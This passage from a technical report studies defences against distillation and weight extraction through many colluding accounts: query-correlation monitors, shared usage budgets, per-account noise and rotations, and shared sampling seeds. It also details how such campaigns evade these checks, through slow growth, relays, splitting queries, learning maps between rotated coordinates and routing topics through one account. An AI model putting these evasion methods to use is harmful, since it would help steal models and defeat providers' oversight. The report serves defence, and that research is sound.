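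The false alarm rate was about twice the intended 1 per cent, and all the false alarms fell in two or three of the 17 weeks. Seventeen weeks is a small sample for estimating so low a rate. The harmless traffic had also changed: the leading pattern among ordinary accounts was 1.14 times as strong as in shuffled data in the development weeks, barely above chance, but 2.22 times as strong in the later weeks. A company would have to keep measuring how coordinated its ordinary accounts are.

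The monitor detects groups that share an unusual topic, for whatever reason, so an alarm doesn't show that anyone is copying the model. In the same 17 weeks, Khilar had harmless groups work through a standard mathematics test from ten accounts, as a team evaluating a model might. The hollowed version flagged these groups every time, and flagged a team with three accounts 34 per cent of the time. The other two versions flagged both sizes of team at least 87 per cent of the time. In the development weeks, questions written by people also set off the monitor more often than machine-generated ones.

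### What a hidden campaign gives up

To test whether campaigns that evade the monitor still collect useful answers, Khilar trained a small language model, SmolLM2-360M, on the answers each campaign would have collected. The model initially solved 3.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. Training on the answers to 3,000 plain queries raised this by 10.4 percentage points, and training on the answers to 3,000 diluted queries raised it by 7.6. The least detectable campaign added only 2.2 points. The best campaign that escaped every detector added 4.4 points, or 42 per cent of the plain campaign's gain. It used problems that another model had rewritten in the style of real users, but only 7.9 per cent of the rewrites passed as user-like.

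So hiding removed much of the gain, at least for this student model on this one test. The result rests on two training runs and 400 problems, and the gains from hidden campaigns were 4 to 18 problems. A different model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, already had most of the skill and gained 9.8 points from 100 queries, and diluting those queries did not reduce its gain.

Detection also comes late. The monitor usually caught the plain campaign in its first week, but by then the attacker had collected 1,640 answers. Those were worth 8.8 points, more than half of the 15.9 points that 10,000 answers were worth.

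An attacker who receives activations may be able to hide without making the attack less effective. Copying a mathematical skill requires mathematics prompts, which stand out, but determining one of the model's linear maps requires only enough varied inputs, which ordinary text can probably supply. Khilar also tested campaigns of randomly chosen real prompts, and the monitor detected none of them in the 17 weeks. Such prompts teach a student model little mathematics, so this hardly matters in chat, but they might work as well as any others for recovering weights.

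### Where the monitor fails

Colluders made up 14 to 50 per cent of the accounts in Khilar's weekly samples, whereas fifty colluders in a service with 100,000 accounts would make up 0.05 per cent. To get closer to that share, Khilar pooled accounts from different weeks into larger populations. When colluders made up 2.5 per cent or less of the accounts, Khilar found no version of the detection method that caught most campaigns while keeping false alarms near 1 per cent.

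When Khilar scored the true group of colluders directly, the group's score still exceeded the threshold at every population size, up to 10,000 accounts. But the monitor no longer picked that group, because several groups of ordinary users showed stronger patterns. Scoring up to 20 groups let the monitor find 93 to 100 per cent of plain campaigns, but only with thresholds set on the data being tested, which no company could do in advance. With thresholds that a company could use, false alarms rose to 5 per cent of harmless samples.

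In a research programme, nine colluders among 200 researchers would make up 4.5 per cent. That share is more favourable for detection, but nine accounts form a weaker pattern than fifty. A new programme would also lack a long record of weeks with only harmless activity from which to set a threshold.

The monitor's reliance on past weeks is a weakness, because the traffic of a slowly growing campaign can become part of what it treats as normal. In one test, the campaign grew slowly over the eight weeks before it reached full size. The hollowed version's detection rate fell from 98 to 32 per cent, and the rates of the other two fell to 2 per cent or less. A longer history doesn't help, because the threshold is set so that only 1 per cent of past scores exceed it, and a single contaminated week makes up 3 per cent of a 31-week history. In the development weeks, freezing the reference before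 the campaign began raised detection from 12 to 44 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for a sudden campaign, but caused false alarms on 5.2 per cent of harmless samples. Khilar considers slow growth the most serious threat to every version.

Relays, such as the one that carried requests from Moonshot's customers, may evade every monitor of this kind. Their queries come from real users, so the α/π bound could apply in full. But a relay account that mixes many people's conversations could look less consistent than one person's account, in which case the bound might not fully apply. Khilar did not simulate relays and calls doing so the most important open experiment.

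The data also have limits. WildChat contains consumer chats, not traffic from software. Khilar had to treat each internet address as an account, although people may share an address or use more than one. The main tests excluded accounts that sent fewer than ten queries a week, so they would miss a patient attacker who stayed below that rate. None of the queries were requests for a model's internals.

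### Combining queries with linkage

Query monitoring works much better when some of the colluding accounts are already known. Khilar assumed that payment or network records had exposed 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts, and added the 50 accounts whose deviations most resembled theirs. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000, this recovered 96 to 100 per cent of the colluders. For a campaign of 50 accounts, that means starting with 15 known accounts and ending with at least 48.

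The figure somewhat overstates real performance, because the test assumed that the company knew how large the campaign was. If the 50 added accounts come on top of the 15 known ones, at least 15 of the resulting 65 must be innocent. Still, the result is much better than the unaided monitor's. Metadata can find the first few colluders, which is the hard part at this scale.

An investigator could also start with the accounts that the monitor flags and follow links in their payment and login records to the rest of the campaign. In the development weeks, almost all the flagged accounts were colluders, though they made up only 12 to 31 per cent of the campaign. This approach would help against Sybil accounts, but the records would add little against real researchers who pool their results. If each researcher had pursued a separate project before exchanging data, their queries would show no coordination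 either.

### Slowing accounts down at random

A company can also test whether accounts work together by intervening. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspect group of accounts in weeks chosen by coin toss. If other accounts become busier in exactly those weeks, they are probably taking over the group's work. Anthropic saw something like this when it banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts and the traffic moved to the second, but a single ban is weaker evidence because traffic may rise afterwards for unrelated reasons.

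Choosing the throttled weeks at random guards against those other reasons. Over twelve weeks, there are 4,094 possible schedules with at least one throttled week and one normal week. The company compares the other accounts' traffic with the schedule it used and with all the schedules it could have used. If fewer than 1 per cent of them fit the traffic as well as the real one, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The method needs no history of harmless weeks, so a slow build-up can't corrupt it.

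Khilar simulated this with 50 colluders. When the flagged group contained about half of them and the campaign moved its work to the rest, the test detected it every time. Campaigns that didn't move the work escaped detection but lost 40 per cent of their output. In 120 runs where no work moved, the test raised one false alarm at the 1 per cent level.

But the test can't distinguish a campaign from an honest team. When 20 legitimate accounts shared a queue of jobs and half of them were throttled, the other half picked up the work, and the test flagged the team in 82 to 98 per cent of runs. A laboratory that moves an urgent experiment to a colleague's account would look the same. The suspect group would also usually include some innocent accounts. Khilar estimates that each detection in a population of 5,000 to 7,500 would mean throttling about 16 to 42 innocent accounts.

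The test also takes twelve weeks. That may be fast enough to catch a distillation campaign that runs for months, but nine researchers with 500 logit vectors each could collect enough to find a model's width on the first day.

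## Counting use across accounts, institutions and providers

A company that can't tell which researchers are pooling their answers can assume that some of them are, and count everyone's use towards a shared total. This is called cross-account accounting. The company doesn't need evidence of collusion or a record of harmless use over previous weeks, and a total for the whole model limits what any group can obtain, whoever belongs to it. However, each person gets a smaller allowance, which in a large programme can become too small to use.

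### Forty researchers and 100 units

Suppose a company decides that nobody should hold more than 100 units of answers about one model, where a unit might be a batch of logit vectors or a fixed amount of leakage. The programme has 40 researchers in ten laboratories of four, with two laboratories at each of five institutions. The company can apply this limit at any of four levels.

| Who shares each total of 100 units | Equal share per researcher | Most that all 40 could pool |
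|---|---|---|
| Nobody: each person has a separate total | 100 | 4,000 |
| The 4 members of a laboratory | 25 | 1,000 |
| The 8 researchers at an institution | 12.5 | 500 |
| All 40 users of the model | 2.5 | 100 |

With equal shares, the last column is always 40 times the one before it, so the company can't make the shares more useful without raising what a full conspiracy could collect. It can choose how large a conspiracy to guard against. If it expects at most five people to collude, it can allow 20 units each, but a sixth colluder takes the group over the limit. A total for each laboratory protects the model only if nobody pools answers outside their own laboratory, since two laboratories working together could reach 200 units.

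Fixed shares also waste whatever people don't use. If only ten of the 40 people are active, 75 of the 100 units go unused. The company could instead cap each person at 10 units and stop everyone once the programme has used 100. That keeps the guarantee against full collusion, but the first ten heavy users can leave nothing for the other 30.

These figures assume that the group learns something new from every answer, which is often too pessimistic. To hide that a model is 4,096 numbers wide, a company would have to release fewer than 4,096 different logit vectors to everyone combined, or about 100 to each of the 40 researchers. But if all 40 ran the same 4,000 prompts and got identical answers, they would have only 4,000 different vectors between them, and a total of distinct answers would include each one only once.

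### Sharing one privacy budget

Research on differential privacy has dealt with this problem for databases. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) compares one global privacy budget with separate budgets for separate groups. Only the global budget gives protection that rests on mathematics alone, but many independent groups would quickly use up any reasonable budget. Separate budgets last longer, but the operator relies on contracts that forbid the groups from sharing what they learn.

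If analysts do share a budget, somebody has to divide it. Pujol, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Budget Sharing for Multi-Analyst Differential Privacy*, give an example with three analysts, a total ε of 1 and a table of COVID-19 deaths in 11 age groups. Alice and Bob each want all 11 counts, while Carol wants only the overall number of deaths. If each of them gets a separate answer at a third of the budget, the noise on every released number has a variance of 18. Carol's expected squared error is therefore 18, while Alice and Bob each have 11 × 18 = 198. (The paper prints these as numbers of people, but they follow from its formula for squared error.)

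If the operator instead uses the whole budget on one noisy table for everybody, each count has a variance of only 2. Alice's and Bob's errors fall to 22. Carol has to add up 11 noisy counts, so her error is also 22, which is higher than if she had worked alone.

Pujol and colleagues therefore require that no analyst get worse answers by joining than by using their share of the budget separately, and that a newcomer who brings a share of the budget never make anyone else's answers worse. They also require the operator to adapt the release to the analysts' questions, because a release that ignores the questions meets the first two requirements but gives poor answers. Their methods meet all three, and one of them can reduce error by a factor of up to √*k* for *k* analysts, or about 6.3 for 40 analysts.

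Analysts who collude learn nothing extra because everyone receives the same release, and the total leakage stays within ε. But each analyst's share of the budget affects only how accurate their answers are. Any analyst can still learn as much as the whole budget allows, so the method doesn't suit a company that trusts some researchers less than others.

The method also needs all the questions in advance, which is unrealistic for exploratory research. Pujol, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Analyst Differential Privacy for Online Query Answering*, found that when questions arrive one at a time, their order can favour some analysts over others. They proved a limit on how many questions any method can answer without leaving any analyst worse off than with a separate share. The system can get around this limit by picking at random whose question it answers next.

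### Tracking who learned what

*DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) combines an overall limit with individual ones. The system keeps a table with a row for each analyst and a column for each summary of the data, such as the number of employees by age, gender and education. Each entry records how much privacy budget that analyst has used on that summary. The operator sets limits for each row, each column and the whole table, and the system refuses any query that would exceed one.

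The system saves budget by reusing its noise. If Alice asks about a summary at ε = 0.5, the system creates a noisy version at that level. When Bob asks about the same summary at ε = 0.3, he gets Alice's version with more noise added. Suppose Alice's answer has a noise variance of 4 and Bob's has 9. Combining the two answers can't bring the variance below 4, which Alice already had, because Bob's answer is hers plus extra noise. If the two errors were independent, the best weighted average would have a variance of about 2.8, so both would gain by colluding. Reusing the noise also keeps their combined ε for that summary at 0.5 instead of 0.8.

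In tests with six analysts, this method answered about two to four times as many queries as independent noise did under the same total. It helps only where requests overlap, because leakage from different summaries still adds up towards the limit for the whole table. In the programme with 40 researchers, everyone could have 100 units' worth of accuracy on the same summary without exceeding the total, but if each asked an unrelated question, they would be back to 2.5 units each.

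Newer work extends the technique to other kinds of noise. *Private Lossless Multiple Release* (2025) describes a patient who trusts the local hospital more than national ones, but doesn't trust any of them not to exchange data. *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to give each recipient nearly the best accuracy their own budget allows, while keeping any colluding group's leakage within the largest single budget in the group. Simply splitting the budget into ten equal releases of the usual kind and averaging them would give ten times the variance of a single release. Wang and colleagues achieve both aims for several standard methods, but prove that the technique can't work with the discrete Gaussian, a popular kind of noise.

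These guarantees all concern individual database records, so they don't carry over directly to a model's weights. The same method could still stop researchers from averaging away noise on activations, since a less trusted researcher could receive a more trusted researcher's copy with extra noise added.

Combining individual budgets with a shared limit also has a flaw. Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Big Bird* that one analyst can then learn more than the individual budget permits, even when nobody colludes. Suppose many analysts take a first measurement and, only if the result is high, ask a follow-up question that uses a lot of budget. The shared budget is then more likely to run out when the true value is high, so an analyst who arrives later and is refused learns something about that value without using any of her own budget.

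By their formula, the proof needs at least 18 other analysts when each person's ε is 1 and over 1,100 when it is 0.1, so a programme of 40 could be large enough if individual budgets are generous. They include DProvDB among the systems whose earlier analyses missed this effect. The effect does not change the limit on what all analysts can learn together.

| Method | Most that one analyst learns if nobody colludes | Most that all learn if everyone colludes |
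|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets with independent noise | Own budget | Sum of all budgets |
| One joint release (Pujol and colleagues) | Whole budget | Whole budget |
| DProvDB (Zhang and He) | Own budget, plus what refusals reveal | Limit for the whole table |

### Genomic beacons

Genetics has a working example of limits of this kind. A genomic beacon answers yes-or-no questions about whether anyone in a collection of genomes has a particular genetic variant. Researchers use beacons to find datasets worth applying for. An attacker can use one to learn that a particular person is in the dataset, which could reveal, for instance, that the person has HIV. According to *Federated discovery and sharing of genomic data using Beacons* (2019), the attacker must already know part of the person's genome, or that of a close relative.

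Suyash Shringarpure and Carlos Bustamante showed in 2015 how to identify someone in a genomic beacon by asking about many variants the person is known to have. *Aftermath of bustamante attack on genomic beacon service* recounts that 5,000 queries were enough in simulations to identify someone in a beacon of 1,000 people, and that the method could also detect relatives. For a beacon of 65 people, 250 variants were enough.

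A "yes" is evidence only if it would have been unlikely without the target. If a share *f* of all copies of a gene carry the variant, a beacon of *N* other people answers "yes" with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^(2*N*),

because each person has two copies. With 1,000 people and a variant found in one copy per thousand, that is about 0.86, so a "yes" means little. For one copy in ten thousand it is 0.18. Jean Louis Raisaro and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that an attacker should therefore start with the rarest variants.

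They also proposed a budget for each pair of user and genome. The beacon multiplies the probabilities of the "yes" answers a user has received about variants in one person's genome, and doesn't let the product fall below a fixed level *p*. With *p* = 0.1, a user could get 15 answers about the more common kind of variant in the example (0.865 to the power of 15 is about 0.11), but only one about the rarer kind. Once the budget is used up, the beacon leaves the person out of that user's results, so a true "yes" may become a false "no".

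A per-user budget works only if each user has one account and users don't collude. A second account starts with a fresh budget, and two accounts with 15 different answers each would bring the product down to about 0.013, which is strong evidence that the target is in the dataset. Even with the much stricter *p* = 0.5, five accounts bring it down to 0.5⁵, or about 0.03.

Oliveira, Sant’Ana and colleagues (2026) say the beacon they describe in *The Portuguese Beacon* is the first to use a protection of this kind. Users who lack permission to see a dataset have to log in and get only yes-or-no answers about it. The login service accepts university accounts as well as Google, Apple, GitHub and other accounts, so someone with two of these might count as two users unless the service links them.

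Oliveira and colleagues defend against collusion mainly by keeping *p* secret. Colluders who know *p* can stop just before the false answers begin and let the next account continue. If they don't know it, they can't tell a false "no" from a true one, and each "no" sets their calculation back. Oliveira and colleagues report that with a high enough *p*, the setback cancels whatever one account had gained.

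The secret may not last long. Someone who knows that her own genome is in the dataset could ask about her own rare variants, note when the answers change to "no", and estimate *p*. The beacon's limit on a single user holds even if everyone knows *p*.

The protection also hinders honest users. Oliveira and colleagues simulated researchers who asked about randomly chosen variants until the first person disappeared from the results.

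| People in the dataset | Average number of accurate queries | Researchers whose first query failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,504 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 10% |
| 25,000 | 8.3 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 32.5 | 0% |

To guarantee protection against full collusion, the beacon would have to keep a single budget per genome, shared by all users. In the smallest dataset, everyone who ever used the service would then have to share the 1.7 queries. Storage is a smaller obstacle. Oliveira and colleagues estimate that budgets for 10,000 users and 100,000 genomes would take up about 10 gigabytes.

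A beacon's operators know which fact they want to hide, and they can tell from public tables of variant frequencies how much each answer reveals. A company that exposes activations has neither advantage, so it would have to estimate much more roughly how much each answer should count against a researcher's limit.

### Pooling without bad intent

Innocent pooling also happens beyond colleagues in one laboratory. Two laboratories may put their recorded activations in one folder for a joint paper, and a doctoral student may inherit a predecessor's files. Many journals and funders also expect researchers to publish their data.

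Publication weakens a per-laboratory limit the most. If the ten laboratories each collect 100 units and publish them all, anyone can download 1,000 units, including people who never applied to the programme. Contracts that forbid sharing would prevent this, but they would also prevent other scientists from checking the results. A company could instead treat publication as a separate request. Answers that stay inside a laboratory would count against that laboratory's total, and published answers would count against a total for the whole model, because anyone can read them. The company would need to decide on each request before publication, since it can't take the answers back afterwards.

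Sometimes a limit fails because people change jobs. Suppose a researcher leaves a laboratory that has collected 80 units, takes a copy of the data with her, and joins a laboratory that has collected 60. If none of the data overlap, the second laboratory now holds 140 units without making any more queries. Moving the 80 units from the first laboratory's account to the second's would be wrong, since her old colleagues still have the data. The company would have to count the 80 units against both laboratories, and then either accept that the second is over its limit or make her delete some of her files, which it could hardly verify.

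All of this makes it hard to say who counts as one party. Zhang and He suggest drawing a graph with a point for each analyst and a line between any two who might collude. Analysts connected by these lines, directly or through others, form a group, and each group gets the full budget. If A might collude with B, and B with C, all three are in one group even if A and C have never met.

This is logical, but the groups can grow quickly. If a line stands for a joint paper, nine collaborations between laboratories are enough to connect all ten in the example, and each researcher's share would fall from 25 units to 2.5. If the company drew lines only between people on the same payroll, it would miss much of the sharing. As a compromise, it could draw lines for current joint projects that use the model, which researchers could declare when they apply. But they would have little incentive to declare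 them if every declaration reduced their allowance.

### Using up everyone's allowance

When people share one limit, a single user can use it up, deliberately or not. A researcher who runs a large experiment in the first week could use all of the programme's 100 units before anyone else has started, and an attacker could do the same just to stop other people's work.

The best-studied case is the Attribution API, a planned web standard for measuring whether people who see an advertisement later buy the product. The browser keeps a privacy budget for each website that asks for reports, and a global budget for all of them. It needs the global budget because the privacy losses to colluding sites add up, as *Cookie Monster* (2024) proved for the design behind the standard. But anyone can register more websites. Tholoniat and colleagues describe a malicious site that sends a visitor through a series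 of other domains with the same owner, each of which requests a report. If each site has a budget of 0.5 and the global budget is 4, as in one of their examples, eight domains could exhaust the global budget in a single visit. An honest shop that the person visited afterwards would get only empty reports.

Tholoniat and colleagues give quotas to the sites that show advertisements and the sites that sell things, and limit how many new domains can open a quota after one deliberate action by the user, such as a click. A limit of two or three is enough for normal browsing. An attacker then needs many domains and many deliberate actions by real people. A cap on requests would be a poor remedy because many honest requests use no budget.

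In tests of the method on real advertising data, an attacker who could perfectly track every device's remaining budget raised the typical error in honest sites' measurements to about 29 per cent with ten domains. Adding more domains, up to 100, made no difference. When the attacker lacked that knowledge, the error was about 5 per cent, close to its level without an attack. The draft standard has adopted the method.

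A research programme would need its own equivalent of a click, something that honest users produce naturally and attackers can't easily multiply. An approved project might work, if the company released part of the shared total for each project instead of for each account. Ten accounts on one project would then have the same combined allowance as one account.

### What a shared total gives away

When a company compares queries across accounts and acts on what it finds, its responses can reveal to one user what another has submitted. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence that stores a rough fingerprint of every image submitted to a classifier and rejects new images that are too similar. The defence is meant to catch attackers who submit many slight variations of one image, possibly from several accounts. The researchers submitted 1,000 images as ordinary users, then submitted those images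 and 1,000 others as an attacker. The system rejected all of the first 1,000 images and none of the others, so the attacker could tell which ones other users had already submitted.

They didn't test a programme that gives out activations, but such a programme would have a similar weakness if it charged only for distinct answers. A researcher could submit a prompt and check whether her balance had gone down. If it hadn't, someone else had already run that prompt. Learning that someone has run an unusual prompt can reveal what a rival laboratory is working on, such as a suspected flaw that it hasn't yet published. Even a display of the remaining total shows how active other researchers have been.

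The company can hide this information from users, but doing so makes the accounting less efficient. It could count every prompt, new or not, against a researcher's own allowance and apply the saving only to the programme's internal total. It could also update the visible total once a month. *Differential Privacy for the Analyst via Private Equilibrium Computation* (Hsu, Roth and Ullman, 2012) offers stronger protection for statistical databases, with a method that makes one analyst's answers hardly depend on what the others ask, even if the others collude or register several accounts.

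Fixing everyone's share in advance is the simplest protection against both exhaustion and leakage. If each of the 40 researchers has 2.5 units and can never draw on anyone else's, nobody can use up another person's allowance or learn anything from a refusal. This is also the least useful arrangement in the first table. Each step towards a more flexible total recovers some of the waste but lets one person's use affect what another can do.

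### Sharing between providers

A developer's shared total misses any queries that go through a cloud platform that doesn't report them. The NSA, CISA and the FBI therefore list information sharing among three immediate steps for American AI companies. They want model developers, cloud platforms and access resellers to compare activity, so that campaigns spread across all of them become visible.

AI providers already share some information with each other. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

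Exchanging warnings is much easier than keeping a shared total of each customer's use. A warning, such as an IP address or the pattern of a fraudulent sign-up, is useful even if only one other company receives it. A shared total would require every provider to recognise the same customer, measure use in the same units, and report it quickly enough for the others to refuse the next request. If a relay opened accounts under a different name with each provider, they could not recognise it as the same customer.

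Privacy law limits what providers can exchange. The European Union's data protection law recognises fraud prevention and network security as legitimate reasons to process personal data, but a company may use only what it needs for the purpose. A list of suspicious accounts is easier to justify under that rule than a running record of everyone's use. Replacing email addresses with codes doesn't necessarily avoid these limits, because the providers must all be able to match the codes and can therefore still single out the same person. Cloud platforms' promises to their customers also restrict sharing. Amazon, for example, promises not to share inputs and outputs with a model's developer, which seems to allow sharing counts of requests but not comparing what the requests were about.

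Competition law raises a different problem, because the companies sharing the data would be rivals. A table of how much each customer uses each model is close to a customer list with sales figures, which competitors generally may not exchange. An agreement to refuse any customer that one company has banned could look like a boycott. The US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but they were referring to technical data, such as the signatures of malicious software. An independent body could hold the combined records and tell each provider only whether a customer had passed the limit. The providers would learn little about each other's business, but they would still have to trust that body with all their customers' data.

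Access to internals requires less cooperation between developers than chat access does. Activations from one developer's model don't help anyone reconstruct another developer's weights, so the developers have no reason to combine their counts of a researcher's use. A developer that offers internals only through its own programme can also count all of that use itself. It would need other companies mainly to warn it about people, such as an applicant who has broken another programme's rules.

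## Changing the answers so that pooling gains less

A company can also change the answers themselves, either by giving each account answers that work well alone but are hard to combine with other accounts' answers, or by putting less information into every answer. The most thorough test of the first approach concerns encoders, which are models that turn an image or a text into a list of numbers for other software to use. This list, called a representation, resembles the activations of one layer, so this work comes closer to model internals than most research on chat models.

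### Noise that grows with coverage

Companies such as OpenAI and Cohere sell access to encoders, and a thief can copy one by training a new model to produce the same representations. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence that relies on how customers' queries differ from thieves'. A customer usually has one task, such as sorting photographs of clothes, and sends inputs whose representations lie close together. A thief who wants to copy the whole encoder needs representations from all over the space.

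B4B estimates how much of the representation space each account has seen. A hash function sorts representations into 4,096 buckets so that similar ones tend to share a bucket, and the service counts how many buckets each account's queries have reached. In tests on SimSiam, an image encoder, ordinary tasks reached fewer than 30 per cent of the buckets after 50,000 queries. Pictures from ImageNet, a collection covering 1,000 kinds of object, reached about 80 per cent after around 100,000 queries.

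The service then adds random noise to the account's answers, with a standard deviation of

σ = λ × (e^(ln(α/λ) × c/β) − 1),

where *c* is the share of buckets touched. The operator chooses a noise level α to apply when coverage reaches β, and a small λ keeps the curve flat before that. Dubiński and colleagues mostly used α = 1, β = 0.8 and λ = 10⁻⁶. An account at 30 per cent coverage then gets a σ of about 0.0002, one at 60 per cent about 0.03, and one at 80 per cent about 1. In their tests a σ of roughly 0.5 reduced classifiers to guessing, and by the formula an account reaches that level at 76 per cent coverage.

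They judged the defence by how well a classifier built on the representations sorted small photographs into ten classes, where guessing gives 10 per cent. An honest user's accuracy barely changed, from 90.4 to 90.2 per cent. After 50,000 ImageNet queries, a thief's copy scored 65.2 per cent without the defence and 35.7 per cent with it. After 100,000, it scored 68.1 per cent without the defence and 12 per cent with it, because the extra queries made the defended answers noisier. Adding the same heavy noise to everyone's answers hurt a thief with 50,000 queries about as much, but it cut the honest user's accuracy to 65.1 per cent.

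These results depend on honest users having narrow interests. A researcher who wants to catalogue everything a layer represents needs activations from every kind of text, so her coverage would look like a thief's. The operator can raise β to spare her, but then a thief also gets clean answers for longer.

*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) applies the same idea to graph neural networks, which make predictions about the points in a network, such as the members of a social network. Real networks contain communities, groups whose members link mostly to each other. ADAGE tracks the share of communities an account's queries have covered and distorts the answers more as that share grows. It can do this whether the model returns class probabilities, full representations or two-dimensional maps of those representations. Xu and colleagues first confirmed on one dataset that varied queries produce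 better stolen copies of a model than similar queries do. They then tested the defence on six datasets and four kinds of model, and report that it made stealing impossible while preserving performance on ordinary tasks.

Several accounts can get around this limit, as they can other per-account limits. If ten accounts each ask about a tenth of the space, each looks like a customer with a narrow task.

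### Different coordinates for every account

B4B counters Sybil accounts by transforming each account's representations in a different, secret way. The service might shuffle the list of numbers in a representation, insert constants at random positions, or apply an affine transformation, which multiplies the list by a matrix and adds a constant list. Two accounts that submit the same picture get different numbers, so a thief must translate one account's numbers into the other's coordinates before training a single copy on both sets.

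To learn the translation, the thief submits the same pictures through both accounts and fits a linear map between the two sets of answers. Dubiński and colleagues gave their simulated thief 100,000 queries in total. With two accounts, the thief used the first 10,000 queries from each to learn the map.

| Defence | Accounts and queries | Accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 100,000 | 68.1% |
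| B4B | 1 × 100,000 | 12.0% |
| B4B | 1 × 50,000 | 35.7% |
| B4B | 2 × 50,000 | 39.6% |
| B4B | 3 × 33,300 | 33.9% |
| B4B | 4 × 25,000 | 34.0% |
| B4B | 5 × 20,000 | 32.7% |
| B4B | 6 × 16,700 | 26.6% |

Splitting 100,000 queries between two accounts worked much better for the thief than sending them all through one. But the second account added less than four points to what a single account achieved with 50,000 queries, and further accounts made the copy worse. With ten accounts, learning the maps used up all the data.

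The last result follows partly from the test's design. Ten accounts have no queries left because each uses all 10,000 of its queries on the map. SimSiam's representations are 2,048 numbers long, so in exact arithmetic 2,049 suitable pairs determine an affine map between two accounts. Noise raises that number, but a careful thief could probably manage with far fewer than 10,000. The thief in the test also had a fixed total of queries, whereas the operators of the 2026 networks could get more by adding accounts.

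Another transformation turns each representation into a string of zeros and ones. It was the hardest to translate, and the translation was still visibly imperfect after 10,000 shared queries. It also reduced accuracy the most for honest users. Their accuracy fell only from 90.4 to 88.8 per cent on the ten-class task, but from 75.5 to 68.4 per cent on photographs of house numbers.

For a language model's activations, the protection again depends on whether the cap counts queries or activation lists. Two colluders who see a layer 4,096 numbers wide in different coordinates need about 4,096 shared lists to translate between their accounts. Five texts of 1,000 tokens would supply these and use only 1 per cent of a 500-query budget, and texts from a public test set wouldn't arouse suspicion. If the budget is 500 activation lists, two accounts can never share enough to learn the full translation.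 Real activations tend to concentrate in fewer directions than the layer has numbers, so 500 lists might still give a useful approximation. But a tight cap and separate coordinates protect a model much better together than either does alone.

### What rotation does to research

A rotation is the least disruptive transformation a company could choose. It changes every number in a list of activations but preserves all lengths, distances and angles, so a researcher can still find out which sentences the model treats as similar.

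Many probes also still work on rotated activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum *w*·*h* of the activations *h*. If the company applies a rotation *R*, the researcher sees *R*·*h*, and a probe with the weights *R*·*w* gives exactly the same result. She doesn't need to know *R*, because she can find those weights by training the probe on the rotated activations. The B4B tests support this. Affine transformations, which include rotations, changed the accuracy of linear classifiers in those tests by a fraction of a percentage point.

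Laboratories whose coordinates are rotated differently cannot directly compare individual units. Suppose two units in a layer have the values (3, 1) when the model reads French. If the two laboratories' coordinates are turned a quarter circle in opposite directions, one sees (−1, 3) and the other sees (1, −3). One would report that the second number is high for French text, and the other that it is low. In a real layer, a random rotation would mix each unit into all 4,096 numbers, so neither laboratory could say anything about a single unit. This would most harm research on the units inside feed-forward blocks, where a single unit may have its own meaning because the model applies its activation function to each number separately.

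Published results also become less useful. If one laboratory publishes the weights of a probe that detects deception, those weights are meaningless in another laboratory's coordinates. The second laboratory can train its own probe but can't check the first one.

The two laboratories could solve the problem by running the same texts and learning to translate between their coordinates, but colluders would do the same. So a company can't let researchers align their data for a replication and still rely on the rotation to keep it apart. It could give both laboratories the same coordinates for an approved joint project and count them as one party. Or it could run a published probe on its own servers, in the model's real coordinates, and return only the scores. Others could then test the probe without seeing new activations, but this wouldn't help with questions that nobody has yet turned into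 a probe.

### Sharing the randomness

With text, a company can also change the answers by controlling their randomness. A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, and the software generates this randomness from a seed, a starting number that the company chooses. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) controls the seeds and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

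The method sorts queries into buckets by meaning and counts how many questions each account has asked in each bucket. A secret function then turns the bucket and the count into a seed. An account's first and second questions about quadratic equations get different seeds, so the answers that account sees are as varied as before. But every account's first such question gets the same seed, and similar questions with the same seed tend to produce similar answers. This resembles consistent noise, except that it adds no error to the answers.

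A distiller with many accounts then collects many near-duplicates. In the simplest case, 100 accounts all send the same 1,000 queries and together receive only 1,000 different answers. The gap between the copy's performance on its training data and on new data normally shrinks with the square root of the number of independent answers, so it would be about ten times larger than with 100,000 independent answers.

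The advantage is smaller when the questions are varied. If a campaign's questions fall into *N* buckets and each account asks *T* questions, Diao and colleagues' bound shrinks as 1/√(*NT*), plus a term for differences between questions in the same bucket. With *K* accounts and ordinary sampling, it would shrink as 1/√(*KT*). For 100 accounts and 20 buckets, the first expression is about 2.2 times the second. Once a campaign covers as many buckets as it has accounts, the bound no longer guarantees any protection.

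The researchers tested the method by training small models on answers from Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model. They wrote ten versions of each question and gave versions in the same bucket matching seeds 70 per cent of the time, to imitate imperfect sorting.

| Test and student model | Before training | After ordinary answers | After answers with shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
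| School mathematics, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Competition mathematics, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

Shared seeds removed between 19 and 44 per cent of the gain, which makes distillation less efficient, but every student still improved considerably. The image results were more sensitive to imperfect sharing. When Diao and colleagues shared 70 per cent of the randomness and sorted 70 per cent of queries correctly, a standard measure of how far the student's images were from real ones rose only from 8.5 to 9.2. It rose to 21.1 when both figures were 90 per cent.

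A distiller who guesses how the buckets work can also send all questions on one topic through one account, which then gets a new seed every time. B4B's coverage measure would not detect this, because it treats an account that covers only one topic as an ordinary customer.

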